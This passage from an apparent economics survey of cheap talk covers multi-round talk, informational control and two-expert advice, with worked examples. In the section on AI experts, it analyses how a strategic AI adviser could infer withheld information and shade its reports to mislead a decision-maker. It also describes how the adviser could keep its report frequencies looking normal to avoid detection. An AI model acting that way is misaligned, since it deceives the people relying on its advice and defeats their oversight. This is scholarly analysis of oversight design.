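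## Conversations with several rounds

A mediator helps by adding randomness that neither party controls. When the bias is small, the two parties can produce this randomness themselves by talking for longer. It helps for the decision-maker to speak, even though she knows nothing that the expert doesn't. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, found that a face-to-face conversation followed by a written report from the expert improves on one-shot talk at almost every bias for which they could construct an equilibrium, including some biases at which a single message would convey nothing.

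### A lottery that neither party controls

The decision-maker helps settle, at random, whether the conversation continues. The two parties use a *jointly controlled lottery*, in which both send random messages simultaneously and the combination determines the outcome. *Long Persuasion Games* (Forges and Koessler, 2006) describes the simplest version. Each party picks one of two messages at random, and the result is heads if the messages match and tails if they differ. As long as one party picks the two messages with equal probability, the chance of heads is ½ whatever the other does.

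Other odds are possible with more messages. Suppose each party picks a whole number from 0 to 8, and they add the two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 9. If either party picks at random, all nine remainders are equally likely. They can agree to stop talking if the remainder is one of four chosen values, which happens with probability 4/9. They have to announce their numbers simultaneously, because a party who spoke second could choose the outcome.

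### The conversation at a bias of 0.1

Goltsman and colleagues set out Krishna and Morgan's construction in general form. At b = 0.1 it works as follows:

1. The expert says whether the state is below or above 0.2. At the same moment, the two parties run the lottery.
2. If the state is below 0.2, the decision-maker chooses 0.1, whatever the lottery's result.
3. If the state is above 0.2, the conversation stops with probability 4/9 and she chooses 0.6.
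4. Otherwise, the expert says whether the state is below or above 0.4, and she chooses 0.3 or 0.7.

Each action is the midpoint of the states that remain possible, so the decision-maker has no reason to choose anything else. The expert's honesty depends on the two cutoffs. At a state of 0.4, the expert wants 0.5, which is 0.2 away from both 0.3 and 0.7, so the expert is indifferent between them in the last step.

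At a state of 0.2, the expert wants 0.3. If the expert says "below", it gets 0.1 and a loss of 0.2², or 0.04. If it says "above", it gets 0.3 if the conversation continues and 0.6 if the conversation stops. The conversation stops with probability 4/9, so the expected loss is 4/9 × 0.3², which is also 0.04. The expert prefers to say "below" in lower states and "above" in higher states.

This works because the expert dislikes risk. For an expert at the cutoff, the action averages 0.433 after "above", which is closer to its ideal of 0.3 than the 0.1 it gets after "below". An expert who cared only about the average action would therefore exaggerate. With squared losses, the chance of ending up with 0.6 is just enough to deter exaggeration.

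If the conversation were certain to continue, an expert in a state slightly below 0.2 would say "above" and get 0.3, almost exactly what it wants. The decision-maker therefore can't control the lottery alone. After hearing "above", she would always continue, because her expected loss is 0.023 if the conversation continues and 0.053 if it stops. The expert can't control the lottery either, because its preference for stopping depends on the state. The expert also mustn't learn the result before its first message, or it would exaggerate whenever it knew that a second question was coming.

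The parties also have to respect a decision to stop. They need no binding promise to do so, since babbling is always an equilibrium. But the decision-maker would like to reopen the conversation, and an expert who expected her to succeed would no longer be honest in the first round.

The decision-maker's loss has three parts:

- States below 0.2 contribute 0.0007.
- States above 0.2 contribute 0.0190 through conversations that stop.
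- States above 0.2 contribute 0.0104 through conversations that continue.

The total loss is 0.0300, compared with 0.0308 for one-shot talk and 0.0100 for full delegation. The second round closes 4% of the gap between one-shot talk and delegation, leaving a loss three times as large as under delegation.

At smaller biases, the expert can describe low states in more detail. With b = 0.05, the expert first says whether the state is below 0.4. If it is, the expert later says whether it is below 0.1. If the state is above 0.4, the conversation stops with probability 5/8, and otherwise the expert says whether the state is below 0.6. The loss is 0.0158, compared with 0.0159 for a single message.

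### Why conversation falls short above 1/8

In both examples, the loss equals b(1 − b)/3, the lowest any mediator can achieve. Two rounds are enough to reach this bound for biases up to 1/8, but no fixed number of rounds is enough for biases between 1/8 and ½.

Goltsman and colleagues start their proof from the condition for reaching the bound, which is that an expert in state 0 must be certain to get its ideal action, b. They show that in a conversation, this condition requires the states that lead to b to form an interval starting at 0, and that no state above the interval can ever lead to b. Since the decision-maker chooses the average of the states she considers possible, the interval must run from 0 to 2b.

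An expert in a state just below 2b wants an action of about 3b. It gets b, which misses by 2b. If it poses as an expert in a higher state, the decision-maker will conclude that the state is above 2b. The expert can arrange to get an action between 2b and ½ + b, the midpoint of the states above 2b. To deter it, the highest of these actions must be at least as bad for it as b is:

½ + b − 3b ≥ 2b, or b ≤ 1/8.

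At b = 0.2, for example, the interval would run from 0 to 0.4. An expert in a state just below 0.4 would get an action of 0.2 but want one of about 0.6. It could exaggerate to get an action between 0.4 and 0.7, and it would prefer any action in that range to 0.2.

The best mediator avoids this problem by sometimes recommending b in high states too. The interval of low states can then be shorter, so the expert at its upper end has less reason to exaggerate. In a conversation, both parties hear every message and see the result of the lottery, so they cannot hide a high state among the low ones in this way. *Games with incomplete information* (Forges, 2019) reviews results showing that a single message from the expert can reproduce the best mediated outcome in the uniform model if the two parties privately observe signals that are correlated with each other but unrelated to the state. However,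 something outside the conversation has to generate these signals.

### Larger biases

Krishna and Morgan's other construction works for biases between 1/8 and 1/√8 (about 0.354). The expert first says whether the state is in a wide middle interval or at one of the two extremes. If it is in the middle, the conversation ends. Otherwise, a lottery determines whether the expert will say which extreme it is at.

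At b = ¼, for instance, the middle interval can run from about 0.078 to 0.97. If the expert says "middle", the decision-maker chooses 0.524. After "extreme", the conversation stops with a probability of about 0.54, in which case she chooses about 0.30, the average of all the extreme states. If the conversation continues, the expert says whether the state is low or high, and she chooses 0.039 or 0.985. The expert is honest here because the two actions are far apart. In a low state it would like a somewhat higher action than 0.039, but 0.985 is much too high.

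The loss is about 0.070, compared with 0.0833 without information. The two-round figure at b = 0.25 in the table below is for the best conversation of this kind.

| Bias b | One-shot talk | Two rounds | Best mediation | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0697 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

In *Straight Talk*, Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) asked whether more than two rounds would help at these biases. In each round of the conversations they studied, the expert has two possible messages and the lottery has two possible results. One of the messages ends the conversation, and so does one of the results. For biases between 1/8 and 1/√8, allowing another round always improves the best conversation of this kind, so there is no best length. Two rounds are enough when the bias is small,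 and longer conversations help at larger biases, whereas in one-shot talk closer preferences support more messages.

A third round works by splitting the high states. In Chen and colleagues' example for b = ¼, experts in states between 0.97 and 0.99 identify themselves before those above 0.99 do. Experts near 0.97 then expect a lower action if they keep talking, so more of them say "middle" at the start. This raises the action after "middle", which makes that message less attractive at the bottom of the range, so more experts there say "extreme". The action for low states, which was too low for an expert in state 0, therefore rises. In this model, anything that brings an expert in state 0 closer to its ideal action also reduces the decision-maker's loss. But the extra message concerns only the top 3% of states, and the loss in the example is still about 0.070.

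As the bias grows, the middle interval expands until it covers almost every state. In this limit, the expert is honest only if the conversation stops with probability 4b²/(1 − 4b²) after the expert says "extreme". This probability reaches 1 at b = 1/√8, so the expert would never get to say which extreme it meant. Chen and colleagues prove that above this bias, no informative conversation of the kind they study can end in finite time. Whether other kinds of conversation would work above this bias is an open question.

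### Talk without a deadline

The idea that long conversations might achieve more than short ones predates its application to the uniform model. Forges traces the jointly controlled lottery to a 1968 report by Aumann, Maschler and Stearns, who studied games that the same two players repeat indefinitely. The report was part of a series on the strategic use of information commissioned by the US Disarmament Agency. Forges later found that similar reasoning applies to a conversation before a single decision. In her 1990 example, an employer talks to a job candidate who privately knows which kinds of task they prefer. Whatever the candidate's preference, they do much better if the two can talk for as long as they like than if they have to stop by a fixed round. The conversation always ends, but no one can say in advance how long it will take.

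*Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) characterises everything two players can achieve through unlimited conversation when one is better informed. In this theory, conversations alternate between signals from the informed player and jointly controlled lotteries. A signal changes the other player's beliefs, but every signal the informed player might send must leave it equally well off, or it would always send the best one. A lottery leaves beliefs unchanged but can change what both players expect to gain. Some outcomes require many alternations, because each lottery makes the informed player willing to reveal a little more.

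The theory assumes a finite number of states and actions, so it doesn't formally cover the uniform model. Chen and colleagues also found it too difficult to use the theory to identify the best conversation in that model.

More rounds of conversation can help one side and hurt the other. In the uniform model they help both on average, because the parties' expected losses always differ by b². But Forges and Koessler give an example in which the expert can prove what it knows, and longer conversation benefits the expert at the decision-maker's expense. With one message, there is an equilibrium in which the expert proves the state and the decision-maker gets her maximum payoff of 10, while the expert gets 2 in one state and 1 in the other. With three rounds, the expert can start with an unreliable hint and then offer proof or not, depending on the outcome of a lottery. The expert then gets 3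 in either state, and the decision-maker's average payoff is 8.3. A decision-maker who can demand evidence immediately may therefore do better to keep the conversation short.

### Acting between messages

In all of these conversations, the decision-maker acts once, at the end. In *Dynamic Strategic Information Transmission* (Golosov, Skreta and colleagues, 2013), she acts after every message. The state stays the same throughout, and she doesn't learn how well her actions have worked until the end, because otherwise she could work out the state from the results.

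An intermediate action can replace the lottery. In one of their examples, a parent decides twice how much to spend on piano lessons, and the teacher always wants a larger amount. The bias is 0.256, so one-shot talk would be uninformative. The teacher first tells the parents of both very weak and very talented children that the child is "interesting", then tells them which it is before the second decision. The first decision has the same effect on the teacher's incentives as a conversation that stops half the time. The parent's loss over the two decisions is 0.144, compared with 0.167 without information. Full delegation would reduce it to 0.131.

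With enough decisions, the expert can reveal the state fully. Suppose the expert cares only about the current period. Golosov and colleagues sort all the states into small groups whose members are far apart but average ½. One group is 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 and 1. The expert first names the group. Since every group averages ½, the decision-maker chooses ½ whichever group is named, and the expert gains nothing by naming the wrong one. In the next period, the expert reveals the state. If b = 0.05 and the state is 3/8, the expert wants a decision of 0.425. Reporting the true state leads to 0.375, which is 0.05 away, while reporting the nearest higher state in the group leads to 0.5, which is 0.075 away. This works for any bias below 1/16.

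However, this requires the decision-maker to make the first decision uninformed, which gives her a loss of 0.0833. At b = 0.05, the loss from full delegation is 0.0025 per decision, so revelation is better only if she has at least 34 decisions to make. She does better still if she can delegate only the first decision. An expert who ignores the future will choose θ + b, from which she can infer the state and make all later decisions correctly, so her total loss is 0.0025.

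An expert who cares about the future is harder to persuade to tell the truth. At b = 1/16 and a state of 3/8, it could name the group that contains 7/16. The first action would still be ½, but all later actions would be 7/16, which is the action it wants. To prevent this, the early actions have to differ between groups, so that an expert who would gain later by naming the wrong group loses as much at the start. These early actions are not the best ones for the decision-maker given what she knows, but she takes them because the expert will reveal the state only if she has followed all its earlier advice, and will otherwise babble for the rest of the game.

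Golosov and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists when both parties are perfectly patient and the bias is at most 1/61, for some beliefs about the state and a long enough horizon. The decision-maker learns the state within about five periods, but her average loss doesn't approach zero as the horizon grows. The longer she will act on the truth, the more the expert can gain by exaggerating, so the early actions have to be more distorted.

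In the uniform model, no scheme of this kind can do better than capped delegation if both parties weight every period equally. A series of actions gives each of them the same average loss per period as a lottery that picks one of those actions. The theorem of Goltsman and colleagues on binding rules therefore still applies, and the average loss is at least b² − 4b³/3. The decision-maker may eventually know the state exactly, but the losses from her early decisions at least cancel out that advantage.

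This limit doesn't apply if the decision-maker is more patient than the expert. For biases below 1/16 and almost any beliefs about the state, Golosov and colleagues find that her average loss approaches zero as she becomes perfectly patient and the horizon grows. If she cares only about the final decision, she can learn the state without any loss. They suggest this may be one reason to hire consultants for short periods rather than keep permanent advisers. But they describe their equilibria as complex and don't claim that anyone uses such schemes.

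Parties who deal with each other repeatedly often face a new problem each time. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) study this case in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*. The decision-maker's best outcome is an equilibrium, because the threat of worse relations in future can keep the adviser honest. But neither this outcome nor anything close to it survives if the parties can renegotiate. After a lie, both may prefer a fresh start to carrying out the punishment, and an adviser who expects this has less reason to be honest. The efficient outcomes that survive are typically compromises between the parties' interests.

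### Two-way talk in the laboratory

Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, tested whether letting both parties speak helps. Participants, who each had private information, played a game in which two people want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Before choosing, either one or both players could send a message. About 80% of messages were truthful under both arrangements, but participants earned more when only one person spoke. The experiment had a single round of messages and no lottery to decide whether talk would continue, so it doesn't test Krishna and Morgan's mechanism. It does suggest that a second speaker can make coordination harder, a problem absent from models in which both parties already know which equilibrium they are playing.

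## Controlling what the expert learns and when it reports

Noise, mediators and longer conversations all leave the expert fully informed, and when the expert is fully informed, nothing does better than capped delegation. That result doesn't apply if the decision-maker can limit what the expert learns, a power economists call *informational control*. She sets how precisely the expert observes the state, but she doesn't see the observation herself, so she still relies on the expert to report it.

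Ivanov (2015), in *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk*, gives an example from defence procurement. Congress sets the budget for a weapon, and the right budget depends on the highest temperature at which the weapon works. The military runs the tests and wants a larger budget than Congress does, but Congress can specify the test temperature. If Congress specifies 40 degrees, the military learns only whether the limit is above or below 40.

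### Why an expert who knows less can reveal more

Fischer and Stocken (2001), in *Imperfect Information and Credible Communication*, showed that the decision-maker can gain from an expert who observes only which interval contains the state. Suppose the expert's bias is b = 0.1 and it learns which fifth of the range from 0 to 1 the state is in. If the state is between 0.4 and 0.6, the expert's best estimate is 0.5 and it wants an action of 0.6. An honest report leads to an action of 0.5, and claiming that the state is in the next interval up leads to 0.7. Both are 0.1 away from the action it wants, so it has no reason to lie.

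A fully informed expert would not be honest here. At a state of 0.58 it wants 0.68, so it would claim the next interval, and it would do the same at any state in the upper half of the true interval. The partly informed expert can't tell which half the state is in, so it doesn't know whether the lie would help it, as in the upper half, or hurt it, as in the lower half.

The general condition is simple. If two neighbouring intervals have widths w and w′, their midpoints are (w + w′)/2 apart. An expert who knows only that the state is in the lower interval wants an action b above that interval's midpoint. It prefers honesty as long as the upper midpoint is at least 2b above the lower one, which means that

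w + w′ ≥ 4b.

Under one-shot talk with a fully informed expert, each interval has to be 4b wider than the one below it. Here, two neighbours only have to span 4b between them, so the intervals needn't grow. Equal intervals of width 2b meet the condition exactly, and the loss is (2b)²/12, or

b²/3.

Ivanov (2010) concluded in *Informational control and organizational design* that controlling the expert's information reverses Dessein's ranking of delegation above communication. Under full delegation, the action is too high by b in every state, but if the expert learns only which interval of width 2b contains the state, the action is exactly right in the middle of each interval and off by b only at the edges. At b = 0.1, the loss with these intervals is 0.0033, against 0.0100 under full delegation and 0.0087 under capped delegation.

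Intervals of width 2b fill the range only when 1/(2b) is a whole number. Otherwise, the decision-maker has to adjust the widths. At b = 0.2, for example, the best division has widths of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the loss is 0.0193. Above b = ¼ no division works, because two adjacent intervals must together span at least 4b, which is more than the whole range. Informational control therefore helps only when the conflict is small or moderate, while capped delegation and mediation remain useful up to b = ½.

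Telling the expert only which interval the state lies in may not be the best way to limit its knowledge. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) cites work by Ambrus and Zhao showing that signals that don't follow the order of the states can help, even in the uniform model.

The expert may welcome the restriction, because its expected loss is still the decision-maker's loss plus b². At b = 0.1, the expert's loss falls from 0.0408 under one-shot talk to 0.0133. *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (Arieli, 2024) similarly found that, in a different setting where the decision-maker has two possible actions, the decision-maker benefits whenever the expert can benefit from having less precise information.

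Keeping the expert partly ignorant works poorly with full delegation, because the expert would still overshoot by b and would also misjudge the state. Ivanov found that controlling the expert's information and delegating to the expert can be substitutes or complements, depending on whether the decision-maker can restrict the expert's choice of actions.

All of this requires an expert whose preferred action depends on the state. This excludes, for example, a salesperson who wants the customer to spend as much as possible, whatever the customer needs. Whitmeyer (2023), in *A More Informed Sender Benefits the Receiver*, proves that when the expert's preferences don't depend on the state, giving the expert better information never makes the decision-maker worse off. The theorem would apply to an AI system that only wanted approval, whatever the facts, so limiting its information would not make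 its advice more useful.

### Experts who pay for their information

An expert may also know less because information is expensive. In Pei's *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015), the expert chooses which distinctions between states to pay for, and the decision-maker can't observe the choice. In every equilibrium, the expert reports everything it knows, roughly because it has no reason to pay for a distinction that it would then conceal.

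In *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani, 2011), the expert can buy trials that each succeed with a probability equal to the state. After k successes in n trials, the best estimate of the state is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The expert can credibly report the exact number of successes only if b(n + 2) ≤ ½. At b = 0.1 this allows at most three trials, and with three the possible estimates are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. These estimates are 2b apart, as are the midpoints in the design with intervals.

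If the decision-maker can see how many trials the expert runs, she can credibly threaten to ignore its advice unless it runs enough of them. Because the expert bears the cost of the trials, she may get more information than she would have paid to collect herself. Argenziano and colleagues find that communication is then better than delegation for moderate biases and costs. Dessein's result, by contrast, assumes that the expert already has its information. Three trials reveal much less than a fully informed expert knows, leaving a loss of 0.0333 at b = 0.1. The argument favours advice over delegation when information is costly to acquire, and weakens as that cost falls.

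### Tests with falling cutoffs

The decision-maker can do better still if the expert learns in stages and reports after each one. In Ivanov's 2015 scheme, she fixes a sequence of tests in advance. Each test shows the expert whether the state is above a cutoff, and the cutoffs fall from one test to the next. The first time the expert reports "above", the decision-maker learns that the state lies between the current cutoff and the previous one, and she will choose the midpoint of that interval whatever the expert says later.

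The expert is honest at each step, but for different reasons depending on the result.

Suppose the state is above the current cutoff. The expert then knows the state fairly precisely and wants an action b higher than its estimate. But it has already reported that the state is below all the earlier cutoffs, so the higher actions are no longer available. The best action it can still get is the one that follows a truthful report.

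Now suppose the state is below the current cutoff, c. The expert knows only that it lies somewhere between 0 and c, with an average of c/2. If it falsely reports "above", it gets an action slightly higher than c, and later tests can't change that. If it is honest, the action will depend on what it learns later. Even if later tests were useless, honesty would lead to an action of c/2, which is b below the expert's ideal. The lie leads to an action at least c/2 − b above its ideal. Honesty is therefore at least as good whenever c/2 − b ≥ b, or

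c ≥ 4b.

This condition doesn't involve the distance between cutoffs. As long as they stay at or above 4b, they can be as close together as the decision-maker likes, and with enough tests she can learn any state above 4b almost exactly. For states below 4b, she can add a final test at 2b. This creates two intervals of width 2b, which satisfy the same condition as in the single-stage design. The state falls below 4b with probability 4b, and the loss there is b²/3. As the number of tests grows, the total loss approaches

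4b³/3.

The order of the tests matters because, if the cutoffs rose instead, the expert would learn precisely that the state was low while higher actions were still available, and it would exaggerate. Falling cutoffs make the reports precise for high states and vague for low ones, the reverse of one-shot talk.

Ivanov works through an example with b = 3/14 and two tests, with cutoffs at 6/7 and 3/7. The decision-maker chooses 13/14 if the expert reports a state above 6/7, 9/14 if it reports a state between the cutoffs, and 3/14 if it reports "below" on both tests.

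- **First test, above 6/7:** the expert wants more than 13/14, so it reports the truth and gets 13/14.
- **First test, below 6/7:** a false report leads to 13/14 and an expected loss for the expert of 1/7. Honesty in both rounds leads to an expected loss of 3/49, less than half as much.
- **Second test, above 3/7:** the expert wants 12/14, and 9/14 is the closest action still available.
- **Second test, below 3/7:** the expert wants 6/14, which is equally far from 3/14 and 9/14, so it is willing to tell the truth.

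With two tests, the decision-maker's loss is about 1/75, or 0.0134. The best single-stage design, which uses two equal intervals, has a loss of 1/48, or 0.0208. Adding more tests would help little at this bias, since the loss with infinitely many tests is about 1/76.

| Bias b | One-shot talk | Full delegation | Capped delegation | Best single-stage intervals | Falling cutoffs, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
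| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0033 | 0.0013 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 0.0193 | 0.0107 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 | 0.0208 | 0.0208 |
| 0.27 | 0.0833 | 0.0729 | 0.0467 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

The advantage over delegation grows as the bias shrinks, because b³ falls faster than b². But a smaller bias requires more tests. At b = 0.1, four tests only reproduce the five intervals of the single-stage design, while eleven reduce the loss to 0.0015. Ivanov notes that if each test is costly, one test with two cutoffs may be better than two tests with one cutoff each, since each additional step reveals little.

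The scheme also depends on which states are likely. If the probability of a state rises in proportion to its value, the average state is 2/3, so even learning for certain that the state is 1 raises the action by only 1/3. The expert will admit to a lower state only if the two actions are at least 2b apart, which is 3/7 when b = 3/14. Since 3/7 is more than 1/3, the scheme gets no information from the expert.

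Falling cutoffs require less commitment than delegation. The decision-maker always chooses the action that is best for her given the reports, so she needn't promise not to overrule the expert. She doesn't have to commit to the sequence of tests either, because if she departs from it, the expert can babble from then on, and she gains nothing. She does need to control what the expert can observe, and when.

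### Tests that depend on earlier reports

Ivanov's *Dynamic Informational Control* (2011) had already described a two-stage procedure that extracts the state exactly if the expert's bias is small enough, and he developed it in a 2013 working paper. The procedure's second test depends on what the expert reported after the first.

In the uniform model, the first test can pair each state below ½ with the state ½ above it. If the state is 0.3, the expert learns that it is either 0.3 or 0.8. After the expert reports a pair, the decision-maker orders a second test that can distinguish only between the two reported states. If the expert reported the wrong pair, the expert learns nothing more.

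With a bias of b = 0.1, an honest expert learns the state and gets an action 0.1 below its ideal, for a loss of 0.01. It won't lie after the second test, because at a state of 0.3 it wants 0.4, which is much closer to 0.3 than to 0.8. If it lies after the first test, it must choose one action without knowing whether the state is 0.3 or 0.8. The best choice, 0.65, is 0.25 from its ideal in either case, for a loss of 0.0625. The expert therefore accepts an action slightly below its ideal in return for learning the state. The same reasoning holds for any bias up to ¼, and the decision-maker's loss is zero.

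However, this fails if the expert already knows which half of the range contains the state, because the first test then reveals the state completely to the expert. An expert who finds that the state is 0.3 can report the pair 0.4 and 0.9, then claim 0.4, and get exactly what it wants. The decision-maker will anticipate this, so the outcome is the same as in one-shot talk.

Ivanov presents falling cutoffs as the more robust scheme. He argues that under this scheme, an expert's private knowledge of whether the state is above or below some level doesn't affect its incentives. This is correct if the expert knows that the state is low, but not in general. In the example with b = 3/14, suppose the expert knows from the start that the state is above 3/7. When the first test shows that the state is below 6/7, the expert's estimate is 9/14 and it wants 12/14. An honest report leads to 9/14, but a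 false report of "above 6/7" leads to 13/14, which is closer to what the expert wants, so it lies.

An expert who secretly runs the second test before reporting on the first is in the same position. If the decision-maker knows about this, she can treat "above 6/7" as meaning just "above 3/7", and her loss rises only from 0.0134 to 0.0221. That is slightly higher than the loss under the best single-stage design but lower than the 0.0328 under capped delegation.

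### Keeping an AI expert partly ignorant

To use these designs with an AI system, the decision-maker must be able to give the system data in stages, and the system must be unable to infer the data it has not yet received.

Staging looks feasible, since she can choose which documents and tools the system has and start a fresh session for each question. Limiting what a model sees need not make it less capable. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares language models that solve each subtask in an isolated context with models that read the full record of their earlier reasoning. Isolation made little difference on familiar kinds of problems but helped on unfamiliar ones, because a model that sees everything can come to rely on irrelevant text outside the current subtask. The paper's argument is about accuracy, and the models had no reason to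 mislead anyone.

But an isolated context doesn't remove what a model learned in training. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris and use this to answer further questions, without writing out its reasoning. The paper describes this ability as a potential obstacle to controlling what models know. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) points out that models can make such inferences even when no single piece of data identifies the answer.

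In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested a more relevant case, in which a model has background knowledge and then sees a new clue. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, but not on any conversations with them. When it later saw typical responses from the chatbots, it could correctly infer the name of at least one of them. Similarly, an AI adviser might combine a deliberately vague test result with what it already knows to make a much more precise estimate than the decision-maker intended. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models can probably infer more.

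These experiments don't test informational control, since the models had nothing to gain from a false report. They therefore don't show how much a strategic adviser could exploit such inferences, but the example with b = 3/14 gives some idea. Suppose the system has worked out the state exactly and the decision-maker still takes its reports at face value. The system can then choose whichever of the three actions is closest to its own ideal. Her loss is 0.0447, more than three times the 0.0134 she expected and almost as high as the 0.0459 under full delegation. If she realises that the system has worked out the state and discounts its reports, the parties return to one-shot talk and her loss rises to 0.0668.

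She might be able to detect the problem over many similar questions. An honest system that knows only its test results will report "above 6/7" one time in seven, while one that knows the state will report it three times in seven. But if the system expects her to check, it has a reason to keep its reports close to the expected frequency.

Informational control is therefore most promising when the system can't work out the state from what it has read, such as when the state is the result of a new physical measurement. It is much less promising when the evidence is a body of text or code that the system must read in full to be useful.

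If the system can't be kept ignorant of the state, the decision-maker may still be able to control what it learns about something else. Jain and Roy study a regional manager who knows local conditions perfectly and wants more factory capacity than headquarters does, especially when demand is strong. Neither party knows future demand, but headquarters can commission a public forecast. A strong forecast widens the conflict and makes the manager's advice less credible, while a weak one narrows it. The forecast can't change the average size of the conflict, only how it varies with the forecast's result.

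In their main example, a forecast that fully reveals demand lets the manager make five credible distinctions about local conditions when demand is weak and none when it is strong. The best forecast is vaguer, and allows four distinctions after one report and two after the other. Headquarters can keep the detailed demand data for itself and publish only the vaguer version. When the best forecast skips an intermediate level of communication in this way, however, it reduces the loss by only about 10% at most.

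## Two experts advising on one question

A decision-maker who can't limit what an expert knows may be able to find another expert who knows the same thing. If both observe the state exactly, either could expose a lie by the other. How much she gains depends mainly on which way the experts are biased and on what she concludes when they disagree. The theorem that nothing beats capped delegation assumes a single expert, so in principle consulting two could bring her loss below its level under capped delegation while she still makes the decision herself.

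### Experts who speak in turn

In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied two fully informed experts who speak in turn, the second after hearing the first. If both experts are biased in the same direction (*like biases*), the decision-maker gains nothing by listening to both.

In one of their examples, the biases are 1/40 and 1/9. The less biased expert alone can divide the range into four intervals, with widths of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the loss is 0.0083. If the more biased expert also advises, there is an equilibrium in which that expert first reports whether the state is above about 0.34, and if it isn't, the less biased expert divides the remaining range into three. This also gives four intervals, but the loss is 0.0247, because with a bias of 1/9 the top interval has to be 4/9 wider than the one below it and so covers about two thirds of the range. Other ways of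 dividing the work between the experts have slightly lower losses (0.0212 for one with three intervals), but none improves on the less biased expert alone.

Experts with *opposing biases* are more useful together. The high expert has bias b and the low expert has bias −b. With b = 1/12, either one alone can describe two intervals, for a loss of 0.028. Together they can describe three, which reduces the loss to 0.016. The high expert says whether the state is below 2/9, and if it isn't, the low expert says whether it is above 7/9. The decision-maker then chooses 1/9, 1/2 or 8/9. Each expert makes its distinction at the end of the range where its report goes against its own interest.

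That is still more than twice the 0.0069 she would lose by delegating fully to either expert. She can do better than delegation only by using the experts to check each other.

### The self-serving test

Suppose the high expert reports a number, and the low expert either accepts it or proposes a correction. The decision-maker tests a correction by assuming that the high expert told the truth. If the low expert would then prefer the correction to the reported number, the correction is *self-serving*, and the decision-maker ignores it. Otherwise she adopts it.

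Suppose b = 0.1 and the report is 0.5. If the report is true, the low expert wants 0.4, so it would prefer any number between 0.3 and 0.5 to the reported one. The decision-maker ignores corrections in that range and adopts all others.

If the state is 0.5, the low expert can't gain by objecting. The best action it can get is 0.3, which is as far from its preferred 0.4 as 0.5 is. But suppose the state is 0.45 and the high expert has exaggerated it to 0.5. The low expert wants 0.35 and can now move the action to 0.3, which is much closer than 0.5. The high expert wanted 0.55, so it would have done better by being honest and getting 0.45. If it exaggerates by more, the low expert can get exactly the action it wants, and the high expert still does worse than by being honest.

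The test fails near the bottom of the range. If the state is 0 and the high expert reports 0.1, a downward correction would pass only if it were below −0.1. No state is that low, so the high expert gets exactly what it wants.

No other rule can fix this. Krishna and Morgan prove that full revelation is impossible when the experts each speak once, in turn. After hearing "0.1", the low expert has the same options whether or not the state really is 0.1. When it is 0.1, the low expert would prefer any lower action, so an honest report of 0.1 can stand only if the low expert has no way to lower the action after hearing it. But then the high expert can report 0.1 when the state is 0, and the low expert cannot lower the action then either.

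The solution is to give up on the lowest states. When the state is below 2b, the high expert says only that, and the decision-maker chooses b. It reports all higher states exactly. States below 2b occur with probability 2b, and the variance within that interval is (2b)²/12, so the loss is

2b × (2b)²/12 = 2b³/3.

The loss with two experts is 2b/3 times the loss of b² under full delegation. At b = 0.1 that is one fifteenth, or 0.0007 compared with 0.0100. The loss is also lower than under capped delegation at every bias below ½, and it is half the loss of 4b³/3 that a decision-maker can approach by testing a single expert with falling cutoffs. With two experts, she also doesn't have to control what anyone learns.

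The decision maker doesn't have to promise anything either, because she always chooses the action that fits her beliefs. In equilibrium the low expert never objects, so the test only describes what she would believe if that expert objected.

### Rebuttal

Krishna and Morgan show that the decision-maker can learn every state if the debate continues for one more step, in which the high expert answers the low expert's correction. This works when the absolute values of the two biases add up to at most ½.

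In one arrangement, when both biases have size b, the decision-maker applies the self-serving test as before to reports of 2b or more. For lower reports, the low expert may propose a smaller number. The high expert then chooses between two actions, which are the low expert's number and the larger of its own original report and the low expert's number plus 2b.

Let b = 0.1 again, and suppose the state is 0.05 but the high expert reports 0.15, the action it wants. The low expert replies "0.05". The high expert must then choose between 0.05 and 0.25. Both are 0.1 away from what it wants, so it is willing to accept 0.05 and gains nothing by exaggerating. Suppose instead that the state is 0.15 and the low expert falsely claims 0.05. The high expert wants 0.25 and takes it. This is worse for the low expert than 0.15, so it would have done better to stay quiet.

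The decision-maker can tell the two cases apart from the rebuttal because the high expert's preferences depend on the state. The alternative to accepting the correction is an action that can be almost as high as twice the sum of the absolute biases. The decision-maker has to find that action believable, so it must lie between 0 and 1, and the sum therefore can't exceed ½. Some proposals for supervising AI systems rely on a similar exchange, in which two systems debate before a judge who knows less than they do.

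### Two extremists

Hearing both experts is useless when both are *extremists*, meaning that each has a bias of at least ½. A high extremist likes an action of 1 at least as much as an action of 0 even when the state is 0.

Suppose two opposing extremists speak in turn, and the decision-maker sometimes chooses an action y that is lower than another action the high expert could have secured. The high expert would accept y only if its ideal action, which is at least θ + ½, were no higher than the midpoint between the two actions. That midpoint is at most (y + 1)/2, so θ could be at most y/2. The decision-maker would realise this and choose an action lower than y, which contradicts the supposition. A similar argument rules out any action higher than another the low expert could have secured. The only action left is ½, which she could have chosen without advice.

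This changes if at least one expert is not an extremist. Two experts with opposing biases of 0.4 are not extremists, although neither could convey any information alone. Under the self-serving test, they reveal every state above 0.8, and the loss is 0.0427, compared with 0.0747 under capped delegation.

### Reports made at the same time

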